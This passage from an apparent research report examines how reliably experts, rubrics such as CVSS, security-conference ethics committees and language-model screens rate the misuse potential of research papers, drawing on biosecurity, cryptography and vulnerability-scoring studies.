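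Several features of the study probably made the experts agree less than they would in practice, and Greene and colleagues list most of them. The projects were borderline by design. iGEM's rules exclude work with the most dangerous pathogens, and the pilot group had removed projects that raised no concern, so the raters had no easy cases to agree on. The average ratings of three of the four projects were also statistically indistinguishable, and when projects barely differ, nearly all the variation in ratings must come from the raters.

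The experts also worked alone. American research institutions that fell under the DURC policy had to use a review group of at least five people. Discussion lets members of a group pool what they know about pathogens, criminals or the odds that an experiment will work. Several participants complained that they had too little information, and the experts could not question the teams as a real committee would.

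These limits give ML conferences little reason to discount the study. Once chairs have removed the obvious false flags, most of the papers left for specialists are borderline, and conferences usually assign only two ethics reviewers, who write their reviews separately. The study is closer to that situation than to a biosecurity committee. Specialists could reach a kappa of 0.49 at NeurIPS and barely beat chance in this study because the NeurIPS papers still included easy cases.

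Experts on bioweapons disagree about the wider threat as well. *Assessing the bioweapons threat* (Boddie, Watson and colleagues, 2015) reported a Delphi survey of 59 of them, in which participants answered in rounds and learned how the group had answered between rounds. This process tends to draw opinions together, but the experts remained far apart on how likely a large-scale attack was in the next ten years. Reviewers who rate the misuse potential of a protein-design paper have to start with a belief about that threat, so some of their disagreement exists before they read the paper.

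### Ethics committees at security conferences

Computer security researchers routinely publish attacks, so their conferences have more practice than most in judging work that could help criminals. The four leading ones are USENIX Security, IEEE S&P, ACM CCS and NDSS. USENIX Security and IEEE S&P set up research ethics committees in 2022, partly in response to a paper known as "Hypocrite Commits". For that study, researchers had submitted deliberately flawed code to the volunteers who maintain the Linux kernel, without asking them first. The researchers' university ethics board decided that this was not research on human subjects, and IEEE S&P accepted the paper for 2021. It was withdrawn after an outcry from the Linux community.

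The committees work much like ethics review at ML conferences, with one or two members reading each flagged paper and questioning its authors. *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, 2026) describes this process based on interviews with 20 security researchers. Half were senior, and most of those had chaired program or ethics committees. The interviewees widely valued the committees as a second opinion. One had seen a paper rejected on ethical grounds at one of the four conferences and accepted at another.

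That is one person's recollection of one paper, and the authors may have fixed the problem between submissions. The conferences' rules also differ, and half the interviewees complained that each conference changes its own rules from year to year. Two committees could therefore apply their rules correctly and still reach opposite decisions about the same paper. Authors face conflicting decisions whether the reviewers disagree or the rules differ, and an ML conference that introduced misuse ratings on its own would create the same problem for them.

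An earlier study, *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research* (Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025), also found inconsistency within the committees' reasoning. It drew on interviews with 24 security researchers, including reviewers and ethics committee members. The interviewees strongly wanted to do ethical research, but they were not consistent in the values they considered, the frameworks they used or the decisions they reached. Many relied on instinct and on what their advisers had taught them. One senior researcher complained of colleagues who insist that ethics is clear-cut, yet think it unethical to attack an American company's firewall and ethical to breach China's national one.

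Reviewers can also share mistaken assumptions about how other people live. One researcher in the study described an American reviewer who objected to an experiment, assuming that students share rooms, which they don't at the researcher's university. A panel entirely from one country might have agreed on this mistaken objection.

Specialists in ethics may not understand the technology, and one interviewee said that committee members don't always know enough to judge the papers they receive. Reviewers told Sri Ramulu and colleagues that, outside their own field, they have to accept the authors' account of the benefits, and often of the methods too. Of 1,154 papers that the four conferences published in 2024, 839 did not discuss ethics. Most of these were theoretical or proposed defences, and many may have had nothing to discuss. But a committee that depends on the authors' description will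 rate a paper that discloses its risks as more dangerous than one that reports the same work without disclosing them.

In 2025, USENIX Security added philosophers to its committee and paired each with a technical member to review papers jointly. Two of the people Hantke and colleagues interviewed said this bridged the gap in knowledge. Interviewees also rated the proposal of using outside experts 4.6 out of 5 on average, one of the highest scores in the study, although the researchers had told them to ignore practical difficulties.

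Neither study measured how often committee members agree. Conferences keep the deliberations confidential, and interviews with volunteers who care about ethics can show what kinds of disagreement occur but not how common they are. NAACL's ethics committee assigned two people to each of 113 papers in 2021, so it had the data to measure agreement, but it reported only that reviewers discussed the paper with each other when they disagreed. The main published figure for agreement among ethics reviewers at a computing conference still comes from the paired reviews at NeurIPS 2021.

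### A narrow question for cryptographers

In November 2026, a group of cryptographers assessed the danger of new research under much more favorable conditions. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had used an internal model to find new results about lattice cryptography. Lattices are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Some lattice problems seem to be hard even for quantum computers, so engineers use them to build encryption that should remain secure when quantum computers can break today's systems. NIST, the US standards agency, has two standards based on module lattices, ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures.

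One of Anthropic's four papers describes a new way for a quantum computer to attack module lattices. It clearly had misuse potential, since standards based on these lattices protect data that spies are already collecting in the hope of decrypting it later. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that rumours spread for two weeks while the work was still private, including false claims that someone had broken RSA, a widely used older system. The day before the papers came out, Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, reported that researchers had formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group amid these rumours.

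Anthropic had shared the results with several of the group's members on 16 November. Two weeks later the group published its conclusions in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Against the NIST standards, the attack needs vastly more computation than the best known attacks, which are themselves far from feasible. With some help from AI models, the group estimated the computation needed to attack the smallest versions of both standards and found that even $2^{1000}$ quantum operations would be far too few. For comparison, the observable universe has roughly $2^{266}$ atoms.

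The attack is still important because its running time is quasi-polynomial, which means that it grows much more slowly than an exponential as each structured component of the lattice gets larger. But the NIST standards keep the component size fixed at 256 and gain security by adding more components. At the sizes in actual use, the new method is slower than the old ones. A reviewer outside the field could easily misread the growth rate and conclude that the encryption was broken.

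Ryan (2026), writing for the security firm Trail of Bits in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, reached the same conclusion. Trail of Bits took no part in the group, but Ryan published a day after the group did, so this was not a blind second rating. His agreement is still useful evidence, since another cryptographer can check the calculation.

The group could answer so confidently because it had a definite question, which was how much computation the attack needs against a particular standard. Cryptographers have shared methods for estimating this and known attacks to compare it with. They didn't have to guess who would misuse the paper or whether the public would suffer, because anyone who could break the standard would threaten everyone who relied on it. The biologists in Greene's study had to estimate the skills of unknown criminals, the chance that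 a student project would work and the harm that might follow, then combine these estimates into a rating from 1 to 5. Two of them could agree on every fact and still give different ratings because they tolerate risk differently.

Some ML papers allow a question as narrow as the cryptographers'. A specialist could test whether a voice-cloning model gets past a bank's voice check, or whether an agent can break into a fully updated server without human help. Two specialists who ran the same test should agree, and either could repeat it if they doubted the result. But reviewers of a paper on tracking pedestrians across cameras usually agree that the method works and disagree about which police forces will use it and how much that matters.

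A technical answer also covers only part of misuse potential. The cryptographers said that it was reasonable to expect improvements to the attack in the near future, and that the key question was whether these would weaken the standards in practice, but they gave no probability. Here they were forecasting, like the biologists, and may have disagreed among themselves. Because they issued a joint statement without individual ratings, outsiders cannot tell how far they agreed beforehand.

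A panel can also judge only what it receives. That same week, the US National Security Agency urged a faster move to new encryption. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Zvi, 2026), a commentator's summary of the press reports, attributes the warning to unpublished discoveries by OpenAI and Anthropic that were separate from the four papers. The group's verdict could therefore be right about those papers and still leave out the more urgent danger. A reviewer who reads a paper without its code could miss a danger in a similar way.

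### Supply, cost and independence

If the NeurIPS kappa of 0.49 held for misuse, a conference might need only a few specialists per paper. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of two specialists' ratings would have a reliability of 0.66, the average of three would reach 0.74, and it would take five to pass 0.80. Ordinary reviewers with a single-rater reliability of 0.2 would need nine to pass 0.67. But on borderline papers the specialists' reliability may be much closer to that of ordinary reviewers, and the conference would then need about as many specialists as ordinary reviewers.

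The largest conference could assign about three specialists to every flagged paper. With five papers each, the 641 ethics reviewers at NeurIPS 2025 could write 3,205 reviews. That is enough to review 1,068 papers three times each, or 5 per cent of submissions, slightly less than the share that reviewers flagged in 2024. To rate all 21,575 submissions three times, each ethics reviewer would have to review about 100 papers.

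Having the right specialist available matters more than the total number of specialists. At NeurIPS in 2021, 47 of the 105 ethics reviewers listed expertise in harmful applications, for 52 papers flagged under that heading, while only 13 listed expertise in legal compliance, for 28 papers. Even the larger group may lack the right expertise for a given paper, because harmful applications covers a very wide range of subjects. A human rights lawyer and a bioweapons researcher could both list it, and neither would necessarily know how telephone fraud works. Conferences also find these reviewers informally. NAACL's chairs began with people they already knew and asked them for more names, and a security conference chair told Hantke and colleagues that they chose people who had worked on ethics in earlier papers.

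Specialists need more time to assess a paper than the flag on it suggests. NeurIPS did not require its ethics reviewers to read whole papers in 2021, but they often had to, and in a short period, because the authors' checklist didn't contain enough information to judge whether the authors had thought about a problem. The cryptographers, who included some of the best people in their field, needed two weeks for a single set of results. If about one in 200 submissions raises a concern about harmful applications, as at earlier NeurIPS conferences, a conference the size of NeurIPS 2025 would need around 108 such panels, each with different members. It could perhaps convene a handful, for the papers where a technical test would resolve most of the disagreement.

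Greene and colleagues raise the possibility of having less experienced people do the first pass, since the experts in their study showed no clear consensus to compare novices against. The students' higher ratings would suit a first pass, which should err towards sending papers on. But they would also send on more harmless work, such as the psilocybin project if the experts were right about it. The researchers say it is too early to dismiss the experts based on one study.

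The people who understand a danger best often have a stake in how it is judged. A lattice cryptographer may have spent a career on the systems under attack and would be embarrassed if they were broken, but would also be the first to spot a real weakness. CIRG lists 21 members, a few of whom have ties to companies such as IBM, and says that all serve in a personal capacity. Anthropic, whose work they assessed, gave them the results and so determined what they could see. At an ML conference, the specialist on voice fraud might work for a company that sells voice models or one that sells protection against them.

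NAACL never assigned an ethics reviewer to a paper by authors from the reviewer's own country, mainly to protect reviewers from reprisals. This was possible because its 38 reviewers came from 22 countries, which also made a pair of reviewers less likely to share the same assumptions. Security conferences have less room to do this because the four leading ones share many reviewers. A second opinion from another conference may come from the same small group, in which case agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

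Mentoring new committee members raises a similar problem. Hantke and colleagues proposed that a junior member review jointly with a senior one for a year. Most interviewees liked the idea, but some worried that mentors would pass on their own biases. Members trained this way would probably agree more, whether or not they had become better judges. The same problem arises when a philosopher and a technical expert write one review together. They combine their knowledge, but the conference gets a single opinion and can't tell how far apart they were at first unless each records a rating before they talk.

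## Whether a structured rubric makes ratings more consistent

Two reviewers who know the same facts about a voice-cloning paper can still rate its misuse potential differently if one considers how badly a fraud would hurt its victims and the other considers how many fraudsters would install the software. A rubric splits the rating into defined questions and describes the answer levels for each, so both reviewers at least answer the same questions. Security and biosecurity researchers already use such rubrics, and some have checked whether people using the same one reach the same result.

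### The questions inside one rating

A single score for misuse potential combines the answers to at least seven questions. A reviewer can look up some answers in the paper or its code, but others are forecasts, and a few depend on the reviewer's values.

| Question | Kind of answer | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| What harm could someone cause with this? | Forecast | Medium |
| How severe would the harm be? | Forecast and value judgement | High |
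| Who would want to cause it? | Forecast | High |
| What skill and resources would they need? | Mostly fact | Low |
| What does the paper add to what is already public? | Fact, then forecast | Medium |
| What would defenders gain from publication? | Forecast and value judgement | High |
| What safeguards have the authors put in place? | Fact | Low |

The last column is a prediction based on the kind of answer. Reviewers should agree most about facts, since any of them can run the code, see whether it works on a laptop and read whether the authors restrict access. A reviewer who never opens the supplementary files will get some of these answers wrong, but checking again would correct them.

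Severity is harder to rate consistently because it mixes a forecast with a value judgement. Two reviewers might agree that one method would let criminals take $500 each from 10,000 people and that another would let them take the life savings of 50, but still disagree about which is worse. More evidence about the papers would not resolve that disagreement.

*Biosecurity Risk Assessment in the Life Sciences* (Himmel, 2023) proposes a toolkit for individual biologists with a shorter list of criteria. It defines misuse potential by how accessible an item is, how easily someone could misuse it and how much harm would follow. This definition leaves out the benefit to defenders, and including that benefit can reverse the conclusion about whether to publish.

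Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe (2020) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that publication reduces misuse only if it helps defenders more than attackers. The attackers' gain depends on whether they would have found the method anyway and whether they can use it. The defenders' gain depends on how much effort people will put into finding a fix, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to get it to everyone who needs it.

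Disclosing a software flaw often favours defenders, because the vendor can write a patch that millions of devices will download. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that ML researchers have borrowed this conclusion from computer security without checking that the same conditions hold. A patch won't enable a grandmother to tell a cloned voice from her grandson's, so defenders have to persuade her, and everyone like her, to hang up and call back.

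The same reasoning can favour publication. If fraudsters can already buy a voice-cloning service, withholding a paper does not hinder them, and it leaves people who build detectors with less to test against. Reviewers who disagree about publication may therefore be disagreeing about what criminals already have, so the rubric needs separate questions about what is already public and how publication would help defenders.

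### One paper and two reviewers

Suppose a conference receives a paper on a model that copies a voice from five seconds of audio. The authors release the code and the model, which runs on a laptop. The model adds a watermark to every clip, but anyone who can edit the code can turn it off. Reviewers A and B both write that the main harm is telephone fraud. They then score six questions from 1 to 4, where a higher score always means more danger.

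| Question | A score of 1 means | A score of 4 means | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Annoyance | Deaths | 3 | 3 |
| Who would do it | Hardly anyone | Many people already commit this crime | 4 | 4 |
| Skill and resources | Specialist staff and a laboratory | A laptop and a free weekend | 4 | 4 |
| What the paper adds | Nothing new | Something nobody could do before | 2 | 3 |
| Defenders' gain | A fix they can use now | Nothing | 3 | 3 |
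| Safeguards | Strict control of access | None | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | | 19 | 20 |

The reviewers' scores differ by one point, all of it from their ratings of what the paper adds. Reviewer A thinks the improvement is small because commercial services can already clone a voice from 30 seconds of audio. Reviewer B thinks that needing only five seconds matters because a voicemail greeting is about that long, and a stranger can record one by calling once. They can look up how much audio existing services need, but they can only forecast whether fraudsters are short of recordings. They now know that this forecast is what they disagree about. If each had given a single overall score, neither would have known why the scores differed.

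Reviewers can reach the same total while disagreeing on individual scores, too. A third reviewer who gave 4 for severity and 1 for what the paper adds, but otherwise agreed with A, would also total 19.

The organiser's method of combining the scores can change which paper looks worse. Suppose the conference also has a paper on making a hospital's scan-reading software miss tumours. Both reviewers give it 4 for severity, 1 for who would do it, 3 for skill and 4 for each of the other questions.

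| | Scores added | Scores multiplied |
|---|---|---|
| Voice cloning, reviewer A | 19 | 864 |
| Voice cloning, reviewer B | 20 | 1,296 |
| Hospital scans, both reviewers | 20 | 768 |

The hospital paper looks more dangerous if the organiser adds A's scores, but the voice-cloning paper does if the organiser multiplies them. Multiplying also turns the small gap between A and B into a large one, since going from 2 to 3 on one question raises the product by half. A step from 1 to 2 then counts for as much as a step from 2 to 4, because both double the product.

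Expected harm is the chance of a harm times its size, which is a good argument for multiplying the likelihood and severity scores. If nobody wants to attack hospital scans, it shouldn't matter much how terrible such an attack would be. But the scores are only labels for levels that aren't evenly spaced. On this form, victims of a harm rated 3 for severity might lose their savings, while victims of a harm rated 4 die, yet multiplying treats the second harm as only a third worse.

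### Vulnerability scores

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is the standard rubric for rating software flaws. Version 3.1 has eight questions, each with two to four defined answers. A formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10, which falls into one of five severity bands from none to critical. CVSS should be close to a best case for a rubric, because many of its questions are technical, the people who answer them do so regularly, and FIRST, the organisation that maintains it, publishes a specification, a user guide and 29 worked examples.

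Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 CVSS users, who averaged six and a half years' experience with the system, to score four security flaws each. They analysed three questions that experienced users had called troublesome and measured agreement with Finn's coefficient, which is 0 when answers vary as much as random picks would and 1 when everyone agrees.

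| Question | Flaw | Most common answer | Finn's coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where can the attack come from? | Malicious web content in Google Chrome | The network, about 70% | 0.33 |
| Where can the attack come from? | Malicious file in Adobe Acrobat | The local machine, about 60% | 0.21 |
| Must a user do something? | Script hidden in a link | Yes, 76% | 0.25 |
| Must a user do something? | Script stored on a web page | Yes, 58% | 0.02 |
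| Does the damage spread beyond the flawed component's security scope? | Five different flaws | No, about 60% | 0.04 to 0.08 |

The answers about the spread of damage are the most worrying. One participant said that if you ask ten people about it, "you get 10 coin tosses". About 60 per cent of users answered no for all five flaws, although the right answer for two of them was yes, according to the official examples. The answers evidently depended on how each person understood the question, and hardly at all on the flaw.

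Users disagreed even where FIRST had published the answer. The official examples state that visiting a page with a stored script counts as an action by the victim, yet 42 per cent of users answered otherwise. About 30 per cent of participants had never read the documentation, and only about a quarter used it while scoring. Those who used it scored more accurately, whereas years of experience and FIRST's training courses made no detectable difference. Together, the personal factors studied explained only about 12 per cent of the variation in accuracy, so Wunder and colleagues blamed the rubric more than the people.

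Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of their original flaws again, mixed with two they hadn't seen before. Sixty-eight per cent of them placed at least one of the repeated flaws in a different severity band.

| Flaw | Repeat ratings | Same band | Lower | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script stored on a web page | 32 | 19 | 5 | 8 |
| Server reveals its software version | 32 | 21 | 5 | 6 |
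| Malicious file in Adobe Acrobat | 27 | 15 | 6 | 6 |
| Missing protection for cookies | 27 | 12 | 8 | 7 |
| All four | 118 | 67 | 24 | 27 |

On the repeat ratings, 43 per cent were in a different band from the first, and about as many rose as fell. The participants hadn't become stricter or more lenient overall, so correcting for strictness would not have helped. If everyone had a 43 per cent chance of changing band on each flaw, about 68 per cent would change at least one of two. That matches the result, so a few careless people probably didn't make most of the changes. People who often disagree with their own earlier ratings are unlikely to agree closely with each other's.

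These figures exaggerate how inconsistent CVSS is in general. The researchers picked two of the flaws for the repeat test because users had disagreed about them more than about similar flaws. The other two were missing precautions, which some participants said CVSS shouldn't cover. But the figures may understate how inconsistent misuse ratings would be. Wunder and colleagues left out the questions about how much damage a flaw could do because the answers depend heavily on context. Participants made 67 comments about missing context for those questions, compared with 3 to 9 for each of the three questions in the study. A question about the severity of fraud needs even more context.

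### Reviewers who start from the total

Even a clearly worded rubric can fail if reviewers choose answers to reach a score they have already decided on. One participant in Wunder's study wanted a flaw to be rated low severity, so he answered that an attacker would need physical access, a choice he knew was arbitrary. Another called the scores a "veneer of objectivity" over the scorer's own opinion. A reviewer who has already decided that a voice-cloning paper is dangerous can similarly raise each answer a little until the total looks right.

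This matters because scoring several questions could otherwise reduce noise, much as averaging several reviewers does. If each answer has an error variance of $\sigma^2$, and the errors on any two questions have a correlation of $\rho$, the error variance of the average of $m$ answers is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\bigl[1+(m-1)\rho\bigr]$$

If a rubric has six questions and the errors in a reviewer's answers are independent, the average of the answers has only 17 per cent of the error variance of a single answer. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it has 58 per cent. A reviewer who chooses answers to fit an overall impression pushes the correlation towards 1, and at 1 the average is no more reliable than a single answer.

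*Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol for payments by AI agents, had eight people from universities and industry assess threats with a rubric of 21 questions, 11 from the latest version of CVSS and ten about AI agents. After two practice cases, they answered the questions but didn't calculate a score or choose a severity band, so they couldn't easily steer the result. Pairs of raters' answers led to the same band 92 per cent of the time, and 111 of the 120 ratings matched the band that an earlier rater had reached alone.

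That is far better than the results for CVSS, but the 92 per cent isn't corrected for chance agreement. If nine in ten threats belonged in one band, two people who assigned bands at random at those rates would agree 82 per cent of the time. Raters can also differ on several of the 21 answers and still put a threat in the same band. The practice cases, the hidden total and the narrow subject may all have helped, but the test wasn't designed to separate their effects. A conference could copy the practice cases and the hidden total with very little effort.

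Experience within one organisation may help too. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (2026) compared the CVSS scores that organisations had given to flaws with identical descriptions and found that Oracle, which had published many CVSS scores, was consistent. Some of this consistency could come from copying, since a scorer who recognises a description can look up the previous score. Copying past scores would still help a conference treat similar papers alike, but reviewers would need a record of past cases, and most of them rate only a handful of papers a year.

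### Agreement within a rubric and between rubrics

Even if everyone who used a rubric agreed, the result would depend on which questions its designers had chosen. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) compared CVSS with three other systems for ranking software flaws, sorting each system's scores into categories. The kappa between CVSS and Microsoft's Exploitability Index was 0.01. It was 0.00 between CVSS and EPSS, which estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw, and no higher than 0.00 between CVSS and any version of the third system, SSVC.

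This isn't necessarily a fault in any of them. FIRST says that CVSS measures severity and that people shouldn't use it to measure risk, so its scores needn't match a forecast of attacks. But users may forget this. In Wunder's sample, 56 per cent used CVSS in their risk assessments.

Two ML conferences could each get consistent misuse ratings from their own reviewers and still come to opposite conclusions about a paper on designing toxins, if one rubric mostly covered severity and the other mostly covered how many people could carry out the misuse. Both conferences would report "misuse potential", so the paper's authors would have no way to know that the two ratings measured different things.

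### Guided questions for biological research

The iGEM study of student biology projects is the most direct test of whether guided questions change a misuse rating. Greene and colleagues had the students rate each project's overall risk twice, once right after reading about it and again after completing a form based on the U.S. government's guide to reviewing dual use research of concern (DURC). The researchers expected some change because people often discover how little they understand something when they have to explain it. The average rating hardly changed (p = 0.83), and no single project's rating changed significantly.

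The test compared averages, so it could have missed the questions pushing some students' ratings up and others down. It also didn't measure whether the students' ratings moved closer together, which is what a conference would want to know. And students may have been reluctant to change a rating they had just written down.

The experts gave their overall ratings only after completing the form, so we don't know how they would have rated the projects without it. Even after the guided questions, their ratings for two projects spanned four of the five levels. Either the form did little to reduce disagreement, or the experts would have disagreed even more without it.

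Greene and colleagues suggest improvements that would apply equally well to ML papers. One is to define terms more clearly. If experts and students rated the psilocybin project differently because they disagreed about whether illegal drugs are a dual-use issue, a sentence in the instructions could have settled it. The researchers also propose giving reviewers background facts, such as how often similar projects succeed and how many people have the skills to misuse them. For the voice-cloning paper, these could be a short list of existing tools and the amount of audio each one needs. A and B would then have started with the same facts about the only question they disagreed on.

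The form produced only general scores for likelihood, severity and overall risk. Greene and colleagues recommend that reviewers also name the specific harm and how it would happen. Without those details, two reviewers might both give a paper 4 for severity when one is imagining a laboratory accident and the other a terrorist attack.

Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, presented a rubric for AI biology tools, an index that RAND Europe built with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. It scores tools by their misuse-relevant capability, their maturity and their availability, according to Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues, in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*. None of these scores requires a guess about who would want to misuse a tool, which should make agreement easier. But the index doesn't disclose which tools reached its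 final assessment. That list might help attackers, but without it outsiders can't do the simplest check on the ratings, which is to score the same tools and see whether they get the same answers. A conference that kept its misuse ratings confidential would face the same trade-off.

### What belongs on the form

Only the student study compared ratings with and without guided questions, and it found no change in the average. The evidence that rubrics make people agree is therefore weak, but there is much stronger evidence that they reveal where people disagree. Wunder and colleagues traced part of the inconsistency in CVSS to one poorly understood question about the spread of damage, which the next version dropped. If users had only rated flaws from 0 to 10, their ratings would not have shown what to fix.

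One participant made the same distinction: "While I like CVSS for the questions it asks, I dislike the scoring." This suggests that a conference should keep reviewers' answers to each question and treat the total score as a rough summary at most.

Security researchers preferred free text to scores for reporting ethical concerns when Hantke and colleagues asked 20 of them to rate possible review-form items from 1 to 5. Free text for the committee averaged 4.55 and free text for the authors 4.35. A yes-or-no flag averaged 3.65, a severity score with labels such as "minor" and "severe" 3.45, and a plain numerical scale 2.55. Supporters of the severity score said it would help chairs decide which cases to look at first. Three interviewees opposed any score because they thought it would make reviewers think less. These are opinions from a small group, but they fit the worked example, where the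 useful information was B's remark about voicemail greetings.

The extra work seems manageable. Wunder's participants took a median of about five minutes to score a flaw. If a misuse rubric took as long, having three reviewers score each of ICML's 24,661 submissions would take about 6,200 hours in total, or around 20 minutes per reviewer. Reviewers would be slower at first, and many would need to search for existing tools before they could judge what a paper adds. In the preliminary survey for the CVSS study, several experts felt worn out after scoring ten flaws, though few conference reviewers have that many papers.

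### What authors can supply

Authors know best how much computing power their method needs and what they have done to restrict the method's use. Conferences increasingly require them to report some of this, which could give reviewers answers to the rubric's factual questions from the start.

On the NeurIPS checklist, authors state whether their paper describes safeguards for the responsible release of data or models with a high risk of misuse, such as language models, image generators and scraped datasets. They can answer yes, no or not applicable, with a short justification, and "not applicable" means that the paper poses no such risk. Reviewers should check that answer, because authors have the most to lose from a high rating and are the first to judge whether the question applies to them.

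USENIX Security went further in 2025 and required an ethics discussion in every paper. Hantke and colleagues report that the conference rejected more than 20 per cent of papers in the first cycle, mainly because the discussion was missing. The chairs counted 245 rejections for breaking submission rules of all kinds in that cycle and 105 in the next. USENIX's later instructions for that year told authors to give ethics its own section just before the references and allowed extra space for it.

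USENIX told authors that they didn't have to follow its 2025 guidelines precisely, but its 2026 rules are stricter. Authors must add an appendix of up to one page called "Ethical Considerations". By default, it should identify everyone the work could affect, describe which harms the authors have reduced and which they haven't, and explain why they decided to do the research and to publish it. Chairs may reject a paper without review if the appendix is missing, incomplete or wrongly named.

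Two chairs will nearly always agree about the name of an appendix because anyone can check it. The rule is therefore very reliable, but it is almost useless as a measure of danger. Two junior researchers told Hantke and colleagues that they copied wording from other papers or had a language model write the section. One argument for the requirement in the interviews was that the most troublesome papers come from authors who don't realise that ethics applies to them. Having to write anything at all may help those authors.

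Another 2026 rule would help a misuse rubric more. USENIX requires authors to make their code and data available to reviewers at submission or explain why they can't. One reason it accepts is the risk that attackers would use the material before defences are ready. Reviewers who have the code can check how much skill the method needs and whether the safeguards work.

Papers on AI agents that break into computers show how much a reviewer could learn from the authors' own statements. *Recognition Without Mitigation* covers 54 such papers, of which 57 per cent recognised dual use: 22 per cent only mentioned the possibility of misuse, and 35 per cent gave a concrete example or consequence. Fifteen per cent included countermeasures, or 33 per cent counting general advice to defenders, such as keeping systems well protected. But 91 per cent described how they had kept the agent from damaging their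 own laboratory or other systems during the experiments.

A rubric's question about safeguards should refer explicitly to people who obtain the method after publication. Otherwise, a reviewer skimming these papers could easily mistake laboratory precautions for protection against misuse. Running an agent in an isolated network protects other computers during the experiment, but it does not stop a criminal who downloads the code afterwards.

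Recognising dual use is also a poor sign that a paper is safe. Of the papers that released their code or prompts, 70 per cent recognised dual use, compared with 44 per cent of those that didn't. Papers that recognised dual use more often offered at least general defensive advice (52 per cent against 9 per cent), but the difference in concrete countermeasures could be due to chance (23 per cent against 4 per cent, p = 0.12). Reviewers who gave credit for acknowledging misuse would often reward papers that had put a working attack tool online.

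Most of these papers predate the 2026 ethics rules, so the figures don't show whether the rules work. They may not, because authors can satisfy most of the rules by listing who might be harmed. Of the six security conferences that the study compared, only USENIX Security requires every paper to describe how its authors have reduced possible harms, and none requires every paper to discuss dual use.

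*Recognition Without Mitigation* recommends changing the question from who could be harmed to "what concrete steps prevent it, and what residual harm is accepted?" The voice-cloning paper would then have to state that the model adds a watermark and that a user can turn it off by editing the code. A reviewer could try to turn it off and time how long it took.

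## Screening submissions with language models

Reviewers who fill in a rubric disagree about some answers and often don't open the code that would settle others. A language model could answer the same questions for every submission within a day and flag papers for people to read closely. No study seems to have compared a model's misuse ratings of ML papers with those of experts. The nearest evidence comes from a screen of biology papers, a system for reviewing the ethics of research on people, and tests of models that review papers for quality.

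### A keyword filter followed by a model

bioRxiv is a website where biologists post papers before peer review. Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, screened the titles and abstracts of 52,713 papers posted there in 2024 and 2025. A program first searched them for the names of dangerous pathogens, toxins and chemicals, and for technical and policy terms. Most of the terms came from the US rules on dual use research of concern (DURC) and from the control lists of the Australia Group, a set of countries that coordinate their export controls. The search kept 2,361 papers, or 4.5 per cent. Such a simple filter also keeps harmless papers, such as a history of anthrax outbreaks, and leaves the second stage to remove them.

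In that stage GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, scored the 1,000 most recent of these papers on 17 criteria. Nine came from the DURC categories, such as making a pathogen more lethal, and three concerned pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. The researchers wrote the other five to catch abstracts that give away too much technical detail. The model scored each criterion from 0 (no evidence) to 5 (explicit evidence) three times, with the criteria in a different order each time. A paper was flagged if it averaged 3 or more on any criterion.

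The model flagged 232 of the 1,000 papers. If ICML 2026 had kept and flagged papers at the same rates, it would have had about 260 papers to check. ICML gives each paper two ethics reviews. At five reviews each, its 56 ethics reviewers could write 280 reviews, enough for only 140 papers.

A high score means that the abstract clearly matches a category, not that the research is dangerous. The prompt's example, a study of how H5N1 bird flu spreads between hamsters, gets a 4 for airborne transmission and a 5 for the pathogen, although health officials need such studies to prepare for an outbreak. Sharma and colleagues state that their flags show where sensitive information is available and do not measure misuse potential.

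They also checked the papers that the keyword filter had rejected. GPT-4.1 or its companion model scored a random sample of 500, and the average across all criteria was 0.02, or 0.34 points per paper over 17 criteria. A 3 on a single criterion is enough for a flag, and the average would have been the same if one paper in nine had a single 3 and every other score was 0. The number of flags in this group would have been more informative.

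Another 500 papers from arXiv, a general preprint server, averaged 0.001. A voice-cloning paper would score 0 on every criterion, because the rubric is about pathogens and toxins. An ML conference would need its own rubric and keywords, and it has no official list of dangerous methods to start from. Topic words such as "surveillance", which NeurIPS chairs have searched for, are much vaguer than the name of a virus.

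### Three runs of the same model

Sharma and colleagues compared GPT-4.1 with GPT-OSS 120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download and run. They measured how consistently each model scored the same paper over three runs.

| | GPT-4.1 | GPT-OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score (0 to 5) | 1.16 | 0.19 |
| Lowest Krippendorff's alpha | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Highest alpha | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Criteria with alpha of at least 0.67 | 8 of 17 | 5 of 17 |

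GPT-4.1 was most consistent on the more factual questions. Alpha was 0.78 for whether a paper involves a pathogen that could spread widely, and 0.33 for whether the abstract describes a way to make or obtain a dangerous agent. Few abstracts do, which lowers alpha even when the runs seldom differ. The study's prompt and reliability results use different names for several other criteria, so it is hard to tell which question each value belongs to.

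By the Spearman-Brown formula, averaging three runs would raise a reliability of 0.33 to 0.60 and one of 0.80 to 0.92. But three runs of GPT-4.1 are more like one reviewer reading a paper three times than like three reviewers. If the model wrongly treated every experiment on ferrets as dangerous, it would do so in every run, and alpha would go up. Agreement between runs therefore doesn't show that the model agrees with experts. Sharma and colleagues had no large-scale human ratings to compare with, and they list this among the study's main limitations.

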